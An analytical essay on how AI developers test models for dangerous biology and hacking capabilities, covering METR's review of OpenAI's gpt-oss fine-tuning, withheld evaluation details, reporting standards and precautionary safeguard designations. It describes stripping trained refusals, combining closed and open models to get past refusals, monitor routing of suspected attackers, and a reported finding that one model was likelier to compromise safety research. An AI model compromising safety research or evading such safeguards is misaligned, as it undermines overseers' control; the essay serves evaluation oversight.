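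The difference almost certainly comes from the recommendation about criteria. METR considers it only partly addressed and leaves it out of the total, while OpenAI lists it among the changes it made.

OpenAI's totals for all the reviewers are harder to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI says it received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. If nine of the 11 were METR's, only two came from other reviewers. METR made six urgent recommendations, so OpenAI could have adopted at most eight urgent ones, not nine. Perhaps two reviewers made the same suggestion and only one marked it urgent. OpenAI's list of changes has only ten entries, which also suggests that it merged some recommendations. It hasn't explained how it counted, but the discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the results.

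According to METR's table, OpenAI accepted most of the advice on elicitation but only a third of the suggestions for additional tests. METR's approval of the elicitation therefore doesn't mean that the tests covered everything they should have.

### Were OpenAI's refusals reasonable?

OpenAI published reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. None of these recommendations is among METR's six, so they presumably came from SecureBio or Kang. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for the recommendations it turned down, but it has publicly explained only three of the 11 it didn't act on.

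One reviewer wanted OpenAI to use best-of-N on all its tests. OpenAI replied that it had already done so in part and that full reruns would bring "limited expected additional gains". Its hacking results support that expectation. In biology, though, it had only tried taking the most common answer on a multiple-choice test, whereas ProtocolQA requires short written answers.

OpenAI gave a forecast rather than a result, and it could have checked that forecast on ProtocolQA for about $1,080. That would cover ten answers to each of the test's 108 questions, assuming a generous 100,000 tokens per answer and the earlier price of $10 per million tokens. A novice would often struggle to pick the correct answer out of ten, which supports OpenAI's position. The refusal is reasonable for hacking, but OpenAI had little evidence to support it on the biology test that mattered most.

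Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping it also suited the company, since it was the test on which o3 had fallen short of the experts. But every model, including o3, also scored below the 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench, so the weakness in troubleshooting wasn't specific to ProtocolQA. OpenAI was right to keep measuring this ability. Whether a model should have to do well on ProtocolQA before it counts as High is a separate question, and OpenAI said that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

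The third recommendation concerned attackers who use two models together. A closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, may refuse the most dangerous parts of a project, and an attacker could use an open model for those parts. The reviewer suggested scoring the closed model's refusals as zero and then replacing them with the open model's answers. OpenAI replied that closed models had refused almost none of its test questions, which were mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the calculation would reveal little.

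This is correct, since a closed model that refuses nothing leaves no gaps for the open model to fill. But it also means the tests can't measure one of the main ways an open model might help an attacker, which is by doing real tasks that closed models would probably refuse. OpenAI mentioned one exception, apparently the long written answers about biological threats, and it could have made the comparison there.

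### The thresholds OpenAI didn't share

OpenAI's weakest answer was on the criteria for High. It told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them.

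Pre-registration means setting a standard before seeing the results, so nobody can change it afterwards to get the answer they want. Outsiders can rely on it only if they can confirm what the standard was and when the developer set it. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds and avoid changing them for each model. As a compromise, they could update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

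In the table of results, the models beat the 80th-percentile expert on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, but not the experts' most common answers. Whether they would pass therefore depends on which standard is used. OpenAI published an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, the 80th-percentile score of 36.4%, but didn't say how many such thresholds a model must cross to count as High.

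The hacking results have a similar problem. Wallace and colleagues say they have no human baseline, yet a caption in their paper refers to 50% as professional human level. They estimate that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts, but they don't explain which of these two scores, if either, would indicate High capability.

It is also unclear how fixed thresholds fit with a holistic decision. If OpenAI's advisory group can overrule the thresholds, a model could cross one and still not count as High. Readers would then need to know both the thresholds and what OpenAI does when a model exceeds them.

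In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the reviewers had pointed out gaps relevant to its decision "which were addressed" through the feedback process. That fairly describes what happened with METR's urgent recommendations on elicitation but overstates what OpenAI did about the criteria.

### The terms of METR's review

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. In the passage about OpenAI's criteria for High, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference.

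The edit therefore affected the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully carried out. Readers know that the draft and the paper differed in a way METR considered relevant, but not what the difference was. It may have been trivial, and companies have ordinary reasons to keep drafts private. METR's disclosure is useful because it shows readers where OpenAI's approval affected the account.

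OpenAI later published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one agreement, testers must get written approval before they publish, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model counts as confidential information. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's agreement may have differed in detail. Terms like these limit what readers can infer from the absence of harsher findings by METR, though they don't make its favourable findings false.

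### Ryan Greenblatt's assessment

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was not convinced by OpenAI's verdict, but he liked much of the process. He thought asking outside experts was a good step and that the choice of reviewers didn't look cherry-picked. He considered the elicitation reasonable for low or moderate effort, by which he meant that OpenAI had not done a substantial research project on how to elicit biological abilities.

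But he did not accept that the tests ruled out High capability in biology. He put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect fit OpenAI's description of High at about 25%, and the chance for o3 at about 35%. If he is right about o3, a score below o3's is not very reassuring. He also noted that the experts had reviewed the method, but that it was unclear what they thought of OpenAI's overall interpretation.

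Greenblatt's percentages are personal guesses. When another commenter argued that gpt-oss did much worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones, he agreed that it might be less capable than it appeared. He tentatively supported the release, even though he rejected the claim that OpenAI had ruled out the danger and guessed that the release might cause around 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. He supported it partly because he expected open models to help safety research, including Redwood's own.

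### How much elicitation is practical?

OpenAI carried out all four of METR's urgent recommendations on elicitation, each of which had to be feasible within 14 business days. It already had the staff, software and computers it needed, and a smaller company would have taken longer. But after the gpt-oss case, a leading developer with a few weeks before a release can't easily argue that it has no time to remove refusals, add relevant training data and give the model repeated attempts.

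Most of the improvement in biology seems to have come from the cheaper steps, removing refusals and adding browsing, so a developer can probably learn a lot without paying for a large training run in every field. These steps are also easier for outsiders to repeat. People have already published versions of other open models with the refusals removed, so OpenAI's point about scarce infrastructure applies mainly to the rest of the training. However, this evidence comes from one model, gpt-oss, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before OpenAI tried to make it dangerous. A model with less training might gain more from the expensive steps.

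The time limit also restricted the review's findings, although an attacker with a copy of the weights has no such deadline. A recommendation that would have taken three months to carry out was out of scope, however much it might have raised the scores.

### Has OpenAI done it again?

OpenAI is not known to have repeated the full exercise of fine-tuning for particular dangers and publishing a response to reviewers on a later model. In late 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify content by safety policy. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* explains that they are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. There was less reason to repeat the study on them because anyone who wanted to train a dangerous version could already download the originals.

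OpenAI's policy no longer promises fine-tuning for closed models, though outsiders still test versions without refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes access to a "railfree" version of the model, without its trained refusals or the protections around it. This matches the first step of the gpt-oss study, removing refusals, but not the specialised training that followed.

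OpenAI also has less need to show that its newest models are below High in biology and hacking, because the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in both fields. It still concludes that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement, the field OpenAI left out of the gpt-oss fine-tuning. In 2025, OpenAI could justify that omission by saying that gpt-oss was nowhere near the threshold. For a much stronger model, it would have to show again that further training couldn't raise the model to High.

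## Should outsiders credit stronger tests that developers keep unpublished?

A developer could have privately trained a model to do better at dangerous tasks, found that it still stayed below the threshold, and published nothing. Publishing the method would help attackers, and competitors might want it too. If such tests exist, critics who judge a company by its system cards are underrating its testing. But outsiders can't see the tests, so they have to decide how much to trust what the company says about them.

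### What the companies have said

Anthropic has given the clearest reasons for keeping tests private. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI companies on what they disclose, and one item is whether they provide the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their risk tests. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic says in its answers about Claude 4 that some of its tests are public. It keeps others private because they contain information that "could create safety risks if shared publicly" and because it doesn't want them to end up in training data, where a model could learn the answers. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic no point for this item.

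This explains why Anthropic hides test questions, but it isn't a claim that the company did more elicitation than its system card describes. Stanford CRFM also quotes Anthropic as sharing its "complete assessment" with outside evaluators and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). That implies the public version is incomplete, but the missing part might be better elicitation or only the test questions. In the same document, Anthropic declines to answer many other questions because the answers are proprietary, but those questions are about its training data, such as its sources and size.

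OpenAI reserves the right to withhold details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which summarises company policies for a panel of graders, OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its capability tests, with redactions for security or proprietary reasons. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI writes that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so some findings may never appear. It came closer to citing unseen evidence when it told METR about internal thresholds that it didn't share.

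According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Google DeepMind's policy sets out what the company might tell a government about a dangerous model. Google DeepMind is not known to have said that it ran stronger dangerous-capability tests than those it published.

None of the three companies is known to have made this reply in full. To do so, a company would have to say that it got more out of a model than its system card shows, that the result was still reassuring, and that publishing the work would be dangerous. Tom Reed and two co-authors suggest something similar in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, where they write that developers may leave out elicitation details because these could aid attackers or have commercial value. They offer this as a possible explanation, not as something a company told them.

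A company that says nothing about stronger tests may have run them with good results, run them with bad results, or not run them at all. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave companies an easy way to remove some of this doubt. Its *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked whether they had fine-tuned their latest model for dangerous tasks as part of safety testing before release. They could answer no, yes in one or two high-risk fields, or yes in three or more.

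The published copy of Anthropic's form doesn't show which box the company ticked. But a company that reported any such fine-tuning would have seen a follow-up question about which fields it covered, and Anthropic's form shows that this question did not appear. So Anthropic seems either to have answered that it did no such fine-tuning or to have skipped the original question.

If Anthropic had secretly fine-tuned Claude Opus 4 for dangerous tasks, it could have ticked a box in the survey and got credit for the work without helping an attacker. That it didn't is weak evidence that it hadn't done the fine-tuning. The evidence is weak because the survey allowed companies to skip questions and warned them not to share confidential information, so a cautious employee might have left the question blank.

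### Which details are dangerous?

Whether secrecy is justified depends on what a company would have to reveal. A company has good reason to withhold the prompt that finally got a model to plan an attack, because an attacker could use it, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of times the testers ran the prompt.

| Detail | Would it help an attacker? | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
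| Test questions and good answers | Yes, if they contain real steps or little-known facts about a pathogen | One example, with the dangerous parts blacked out |
| Prompts and scaffolding that worked | Often, because an attacker could reuse them | The type of technique and how much it raised the score |
| Fine-tuning data | Often | Its general subject and the number of examples |
| Tools the model had | Rarely | A list |
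| Attempts per task and token budget | Rarely | The numbers |
| Refusal rate | Rarely, since users can estimate it for themselves | The rate for the version tested |
| Score that would change the verdict | Rarely | The score and the date when the developer set it |

Specialists have already done much of this sorting for biology and chemistry. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard with 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They changed or removed criteria that biosecurity experts, outside testers or people familiar with the companies' own testing flagged as sensitive.

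Under the remaining criteria, developers should report the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs, and the results under other conditions. They should also say which scores would rule a danger in or out, whether they set those scores in advance, and how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. People with good reason to worry about leaks had a chance to object to these criteria.

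McCaslin and colleagues show that a developer would need to disclose little about its test, and nothing that would help anyone make a weapon. In their sample text, an invented developer says it registered in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a novice with a science degree, would be strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work as well as an expert. A higher score would be minor evidence of danger and would call for more testing. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers probably wouldn't use.

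They also give a sample test question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name, the trait and the procedure blacked out. Readers can still see that the question demands a detailed protocol and is of about average difficulty for the test, and they can see roughly how long the hidden passages are. OpenAI published a partly redacted question of its own in 2024, as Reed and colleagues point out, so the companies know how to publish questions this way.

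A security officer might object that details which are harmless individually can help an attacker when combined. If a company publishes the model's tools, the number of attempts and the gain from each technique, an attacker learns which model to choose and where to put his effort. If the score rose sharply after the testers added a web browser, for example, he would know to add one too.

OpenAI accepted this risk with gpt-oss, which anyone can download and retrain, when it published the effects of repeated attempts and browsing. It would be odd to claim that similar facts are too dangerous to publish about a model the company controls. The comparison is imperfect because the best closed models are more capable than gpt-oss, so advice on using them is more useful. But an attacker who wants to use a closed model also has to get past the company's safeguards or steal the weights.

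Refusal rates are more sensitive, because attackers can learn from a low rate that the public version is poorly protected. But they can also learn this by asking it a few questions. If the testers removed the refusals first, as they should when measuring ability, the rate applies to a version the public can't use.

Anthropic worries that published test questions could end up in training data, which is a sound reason to hide most of them. A model that has memorised the answers may get a high score without having the ability, which makes any score hard to interpret. But a model can't cheat by learning that it will get ten attempts, and Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one example is much less risky than publishing a whole test.

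The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons. Stanford CRFM quotes Anthropic as saying that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has evaluated its models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024 and shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Anthropic can't publish details that the agency doesn't give it. Readers still depend on Anthropic to report the outcome, but they don't have to rely only on the company's own testing, because the agency has the expertise and doesn't sell the model.

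Trade secrecy protects the company's business, not the public. A company may reasonably hide the design of a clever scaffold, but it can still say that the model used one, made ten attempts at each task, and could use up to 2 million tokens per attempt. It is hard to think of any safety reason to hide the score that would change the verdict. The company already knows that score, so publishing it should not add to any temptation to keep its models just below it.

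### What three companies left out in 2025

Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. For most tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately, then all three authors met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Because time was short, only one analyst did the initial grading for Gemini. The authors sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections before publishing.

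At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the summary. Reporting on individual tests met a smaller share. OpenAI's reporting on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete results that would have disproved the company's conclusion.

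A company could still get credit for a detail missing from its report if it said it had withheld the detail because it was sensitive and an outside party vouched for it. Even so, no report fully met the elicitation criterion. So none of the three companies had both given a security reason for withholding the missing details and had an outside party confirm them.

Some of the omissions are hard to explain as safety precautions. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to create. Only Google DeepMind published confidence intervals for its score, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published for comparison. Since at least one competitor had published each of these details, the others could probably have done so safely.

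Small omissions can also change how readers interpret a score. OpenAI used an easier form of the virology test, in which the model picks one answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so the newer model looked no better. SecureBio later tested them on the harder form, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which form it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But a sentence explaining that the easier form might hide an improvement would have helped readers without endangering anyone.

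Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly came within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers who had seen the human scores would have had far more reason to question the company's verdict.

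A broader survey also suggests that omissions often come from habit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 reports on leading AI systems, written by developers and outside testers, from 0 (topic not mentioned) to 2 (topic covered thoroughly). The reports averaged 1.15 for explaining the test procedure but only 0.35 for describing the testers' access to the model and their resources, such as time, money and computing power. Overall averages for four of Google DeepMind's documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. A firm rule against publishing dangerous details would probably have produced more consistent scores, though the documents covered different models and weren't all the same kind of report.

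Reed's comparison covers only three reports from spring 2025 and only tests in chemistry and biology. Reed and coauthors have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

### Anthropic's 2026 results

More detail doesn't necessarily make results easier to check. In 2026, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some of the headline scores depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets, or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public.

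The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They thought Anthropic was better than both at comparing its models with competitors' models and at disclosing when test material had got into training data, but found that it had stopped disclosing some details about this contamination.

These findings somewhat support the idea that developers have strong unpublished methods. If Anthropic can get scores that nobody else can reproduce, it probably has better ways of running its models than outsiders do. But these are high scores that help sell the model, while critics of elicitation worry about low scores on dangerous tasks. Readers would want to know whether Anthropic's testers used the same software and computing budgets when they measured a model's ability to help with a weapon, which the company could disclose without describing the software.

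Simula also reports that Anthropic added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. There may be good security reasons for this, but outsiders who test the public version may mistake a low score caused by the safeguard for a lack of ability. This makes the company's own tests more important and also harder for outsiders to check.

### Letting someone else see the evidence

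When a company can't publish sensitive details of its elicitation, McCaslin and colleagues recommend in their standard that it give them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that party in the model report. Reed and colleagues suggest that this party should check whether the elicitation followed best practice and publish its finding. Some of McCaslin's co-authors work for METR and SecureBio, which already do this sort of testing, so they know what is practical but might also benefit if companies adopted the idea.

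METR's review of gpt-oss came close to such a statement, although METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. METR also publicly criticised Anthropic's February 2026 evidence on automated research, but that dispute wasn't about a secret round of elicitation.

In February 2026, Anthropic set out a more formal process for its Risk Reports. Outside reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the company's reasoning and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They also say whether any of the hidden material matters to their disagreements with the company. They can't reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism. Anthropic chooses the reviewers but excludes anyone with a financial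 interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff.

The policy requires this review only when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic currently defines "highly capable" models as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. It could therefore redact all its work on eliciting biological abilities without being required to bring in a reviewer, as long as none of the models covered met that threshold. Readers most need a reviewer in fields like biology, where the company has the best reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says it is working towards outside review of its Risk Reports in general, but calls this an experiment.

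Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the Future of Life Institute lists the same two conditions in the April 2026 version. The institute also notes that the policy doesn't cover hacking, which Anthropic handles in a separate compliance framework. A reviewer could therefore approve a whole Risk Report without seeing how hard the company tried to get a model to hack.

Governments can see some information that developers don't publish. Anthropic told Future of Life Institute that it notifies the US government when a model needs the stronger safeguards it calls ASL-3, or any beyond those. Google DeepMind may share test results with a government if a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with. As of July 2026, Future of Life Institute had found no written requirement for OpenAI to notify any outside body if a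 model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk.

The commitments by Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply only after the developer has decided that a model is dangerous, or at least needs stronger protection, so neither applies when weak elicitation leads a developer to clear a dangerous model. Testing by government institutes before release is more useful here because the institutes can look for abilities that the company missed. The US and UK institutes tested Claude Opus 4 in this way, and OpenAI has also worked with both. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes what appear to be OpenAI's answers, which list three private organisations that also tested a model, including METR, and state that payment didn't depend on what they found.

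European rules give a regulator more access to a company's files. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice on AI must send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model the code covers, explaining how they analysed its risks and why they went ahead with it. They must also keep records of their evaluations for at least ten years and hand them over if the AI Office asks. Those records would presumably include any unpublished round of fine-tuning, so a company that falsely claimed to have done one could be asked for records it doesn't have. But companies can send the report to the AI Office without publishing it, and readers don't get the office's opinion of the tests.

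According to the Future of Life Institute, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish transparency reports, review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and explain material changes within 30 days. Laws in New York and Illinois contain similar provisions. These provisions help readers hold a company to its stated method, but readers can't tell from a public document whether the company ran a test that the document leaves out.

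### How far should a claim move a reader?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has run strong private tests with reassuring results. The company then says it has done "extensive internal testing" that it can't describe. If companies that had run such tests would say this 90% of the time, and other companies would say it 30% of the time, the reader should now believe it with a probability of 43%:

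(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The 30% doesn't assume that companies often lie. A company could honestly call its testing extensive after trying a few more prompts.

If an independent reviewer who had seen the tests confirmed them, the figure would rise much further. If the reviewer had a 90% chance of confirming real tests and a 3% chance of wrongly confirming weak or missing ones, the reader's 20% would become about 88%. These numbers are invented, but the rise is large because the reviewer so rarely makes that mistake. A reviewer who depended on the company for work, or needed its approval to publish, would deserve less confidence.

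If the company says nothing, the reader has no reason to raise the 20% estimate. If companies with strong private tests stayed silent half the time and other companies stayed silent 70% of the time, silence would lower the estimate to about 15%.

A company benefits if outsiders believe its model lacks dangerous capabilities, because it can then release the model with lighter safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues give examples from other industries where the private evidence was worse than the public claims. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These examples were chosen as warnings, so they don't show how often companies mislead the public.

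AI companies have published some unfavourable findings about themselves, but their record also gives reasons for caution. Anthropic published its staff's unflattering forecasts for Claude 3 Opus with no commercial reason to do so, but later played down the under-elicitation that Hubinger conceded. Its 2026 system card included a finding by the UK's AI institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, but Simula criticises Anthropic for placing this quietly under a reassuring headline. OpenAI described its response to METR's advice almost exactly as METR did, but presented its weaker promise on fine-tuning as added detail.

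In these cases the companies' factual statements held up better than their descriptions of their own work, so a specific claim deserves more credit than a general one. A developer could say, "We fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples, gave it 50 attempts at each task, and its score rose from 20% to 34% against a limit of 60%," without revealing anything dangerous, and an employee who knew this was false could report it. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff, so many people could object to a false claim. A remark to a journalist about unspecified private tests has no such check, and it shouldn't persuade anyone who found the published tests too weak.

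## Do precautionary safeguards make the exact verdict unimportant?

A developer doesn't have to ask outsiders to trust its tests if it protects the model as though the tests had found dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it couldn't, Anthropic committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

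This rule is attractive because it makes some mistakes harmless. The invented developer from earlier has a danger line of 60% on a set of hacking challenges. Suppose its testers get 45%, and it admits that better elicitation might add 20 points. It can't rule out the danger, so it applies the stronger safeguards. The public then gets the same protection whether the model's true ability is 50% or 65%, so an outsider's score of 65% wouldn't change the decision.

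A precautionary rule protects the public only if the developer admits that its score may be too low. If its testers get 20% and it wrongly believes better elicitation would add at most 10 points, it will clear the model even if an attacker could get 65%.

Companies have announced precautionary safeguards in their own documents, but no company is known to have used them to answer criticism of how it elicits capabilities in tests.

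### Designations since May 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 explains that the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stronger set of safeguards, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had passed its weapons threshold. Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

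OpenAI took the same position two months later on ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web and on a computer. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI used almost the same wording for gpt-5-thinking. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who couldn't say for sure that ChatGPT agent was dangerous, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections.

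OpenAI had described GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. It could no longer rule out High for the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, so it treated that model as High as a precaution. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. His words suggest that OpenAI had found a dangerous ability, while in the system card OpenAI claims only that it could not rule one out. The difference has no effect on the safeguards, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model can do.

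According to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest threshold. Less than a month later, in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level in cybersecurity.

| Date | Model | Field | Developer's position on the threshold |
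|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Could not clearly rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Had no definitive evidence of High |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Biology and chemistry | Had no definitive evidence of High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Could not rule out High |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Could not rule out Critical, then placed the model there |

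### Why weak evidence can justify a precaution

For Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in activating the stronger safeguards in May 2025.

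These conclusions are compatible because a low score is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model that does badly on questions about laboratory work probably adds little danger, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, because a weapon-maker also needs physical skill, a laboratory and time to fix failed experiments. Models had already matched or passed expert scores on most of the public question sets, so the tests could no longer show that the models were harmless, and they had never been able to show that the models were dangerous.

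To justify a precaution, a developer needs to show only a realistic possibility of serious harm, but to clear a model, it must establish an upper limit on what the model can do. Poor elicitation therefore undermines a clearance much more than a precaution. Better elicitation would have made Opus 4 look more dangerous, but Anthropic had already decided to treat it as dangerous.

One of Anthropic's own tests shows how willing the company was to act on uncertain evidence. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much by Anthropic's calculation.

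Anthropic had decided that an improvement of 2.8x or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5x or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 fell below the lower threshold. Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the danger, though a company looking for an excuse could have cited it as a pass. The upper threshold was less useful. Ho and Berg point out that five times the 25% baseline is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not given the range.

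Their argument also applies to OpenAI. Ho and Berg regarded OpenAI's o4-mini as broadly as capable as Opus 4, but couldn't tell how it would have done on Anthropic's planning test. If ambiguous evidence justified precautionary safeguards for Opus 4, OpenAI needed a good reason to release o4-mini without them. OpenAI first took this kind of precaution in July.

### The sibling model left outside

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without the stronger safeguards on the same day it applied them to Opus 4. For Sonnet, the company still had to rule out dangerous capabilities in the usual way, so the strength of its elicitation mattered as much as ever. Stein-Perlman had objected that being less capable than Opus didn't make Sonnet safe.

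| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological weapon | 2.8x or less is acceptable | 1.70x | 2.53x |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

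Sonnet stayed below the threshold in the planning test and on weapons knowledge. On the two long virology tasks, it scored between the threshold for ruling the danger out and the threshold for ruling it in, where Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic correctly wrote that Sonnet remained below the upper threshold, but a clearance depends on scoring below the lower one. Sonnet also scored above the expert average on the virology questions. Anthropic gave this little weight because an earlier model had already done so.

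The planning test was the best evidence for the verdict, but Anthropic disclosed that the participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further work and didn't expect it to change the conclusion. The groups were also small. Anthropic reports average scores of 42%, plus or minus 11 points, with Sonnet and 25%, plus or minus 13, without it. If the true averages were 49% and 17%, both within those ranges, the improvement would be about 2.9x and Sonnet would exceed the limit.

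Anthropic also had evidence that didn't depend on a score. Deloitte's biosecurity experts tested Sonnet over several days and found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. They reported that both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Together, the evidence makes it likely that Sonnet was less dangerous than Opus. But the verdict also requires Sonnet to fall below the threshold, and Anthropic had just conceded that it didn't know whether Opus did.

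Sonnet's lighter safeguards limited what the precaution on Opus could achieve, because an attacker could switch from Opus to Sonnet. In the planning test, Opus added 38 points to the average score and Sonnet added 17. So even if nobody could misuse Opus, an attacker who got past Sonnet's safeguards would still get almost half the benefit. Those safeguards included training to refuse dangerous requests, which might have stopped them. They could also have used another company's model.

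OpenAI's hacking safeguards rely on a cleared model more directly. The company's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors look for suspicious activity on GPT-5.3-Codex and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. If OpenAI's testers had underestimated GPT-5.2, the safeguard would give a suspected attacker a more useful tool than the company intended. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly allowed the company to replace a model it couldn't protect with one below the threshold.

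### The next threshold up

A company that adopts stronger safeguards as a precaution also has to rule out the need for the next level, so elicitation matters again, at a higher level of harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a follow-up assessment to confirm that a model under ASL-3 didn't need the next set of safeguards, ASL-4, using the same procedure as the first assessment. Testers had to remove refusals, carry out at least basic fine-tuning, and show that researchers with enough resources to represent realistic attackers couldn't get dangerous results.

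The lower weapons threshold concerned people with a basic technical background. The next threshold concerned state programmes with moderate resources, which a model might help by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. Anthropic judged that Opus 4 was still far from this higher threshold. Opus 4 did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on short computational biology tasks and couldn't complete them consistently, even though Anthropic reports extensive efforts to elicit its capabilities with specialised tools. Outside experts also thought it unlikely to help specialists much to develop new threats.

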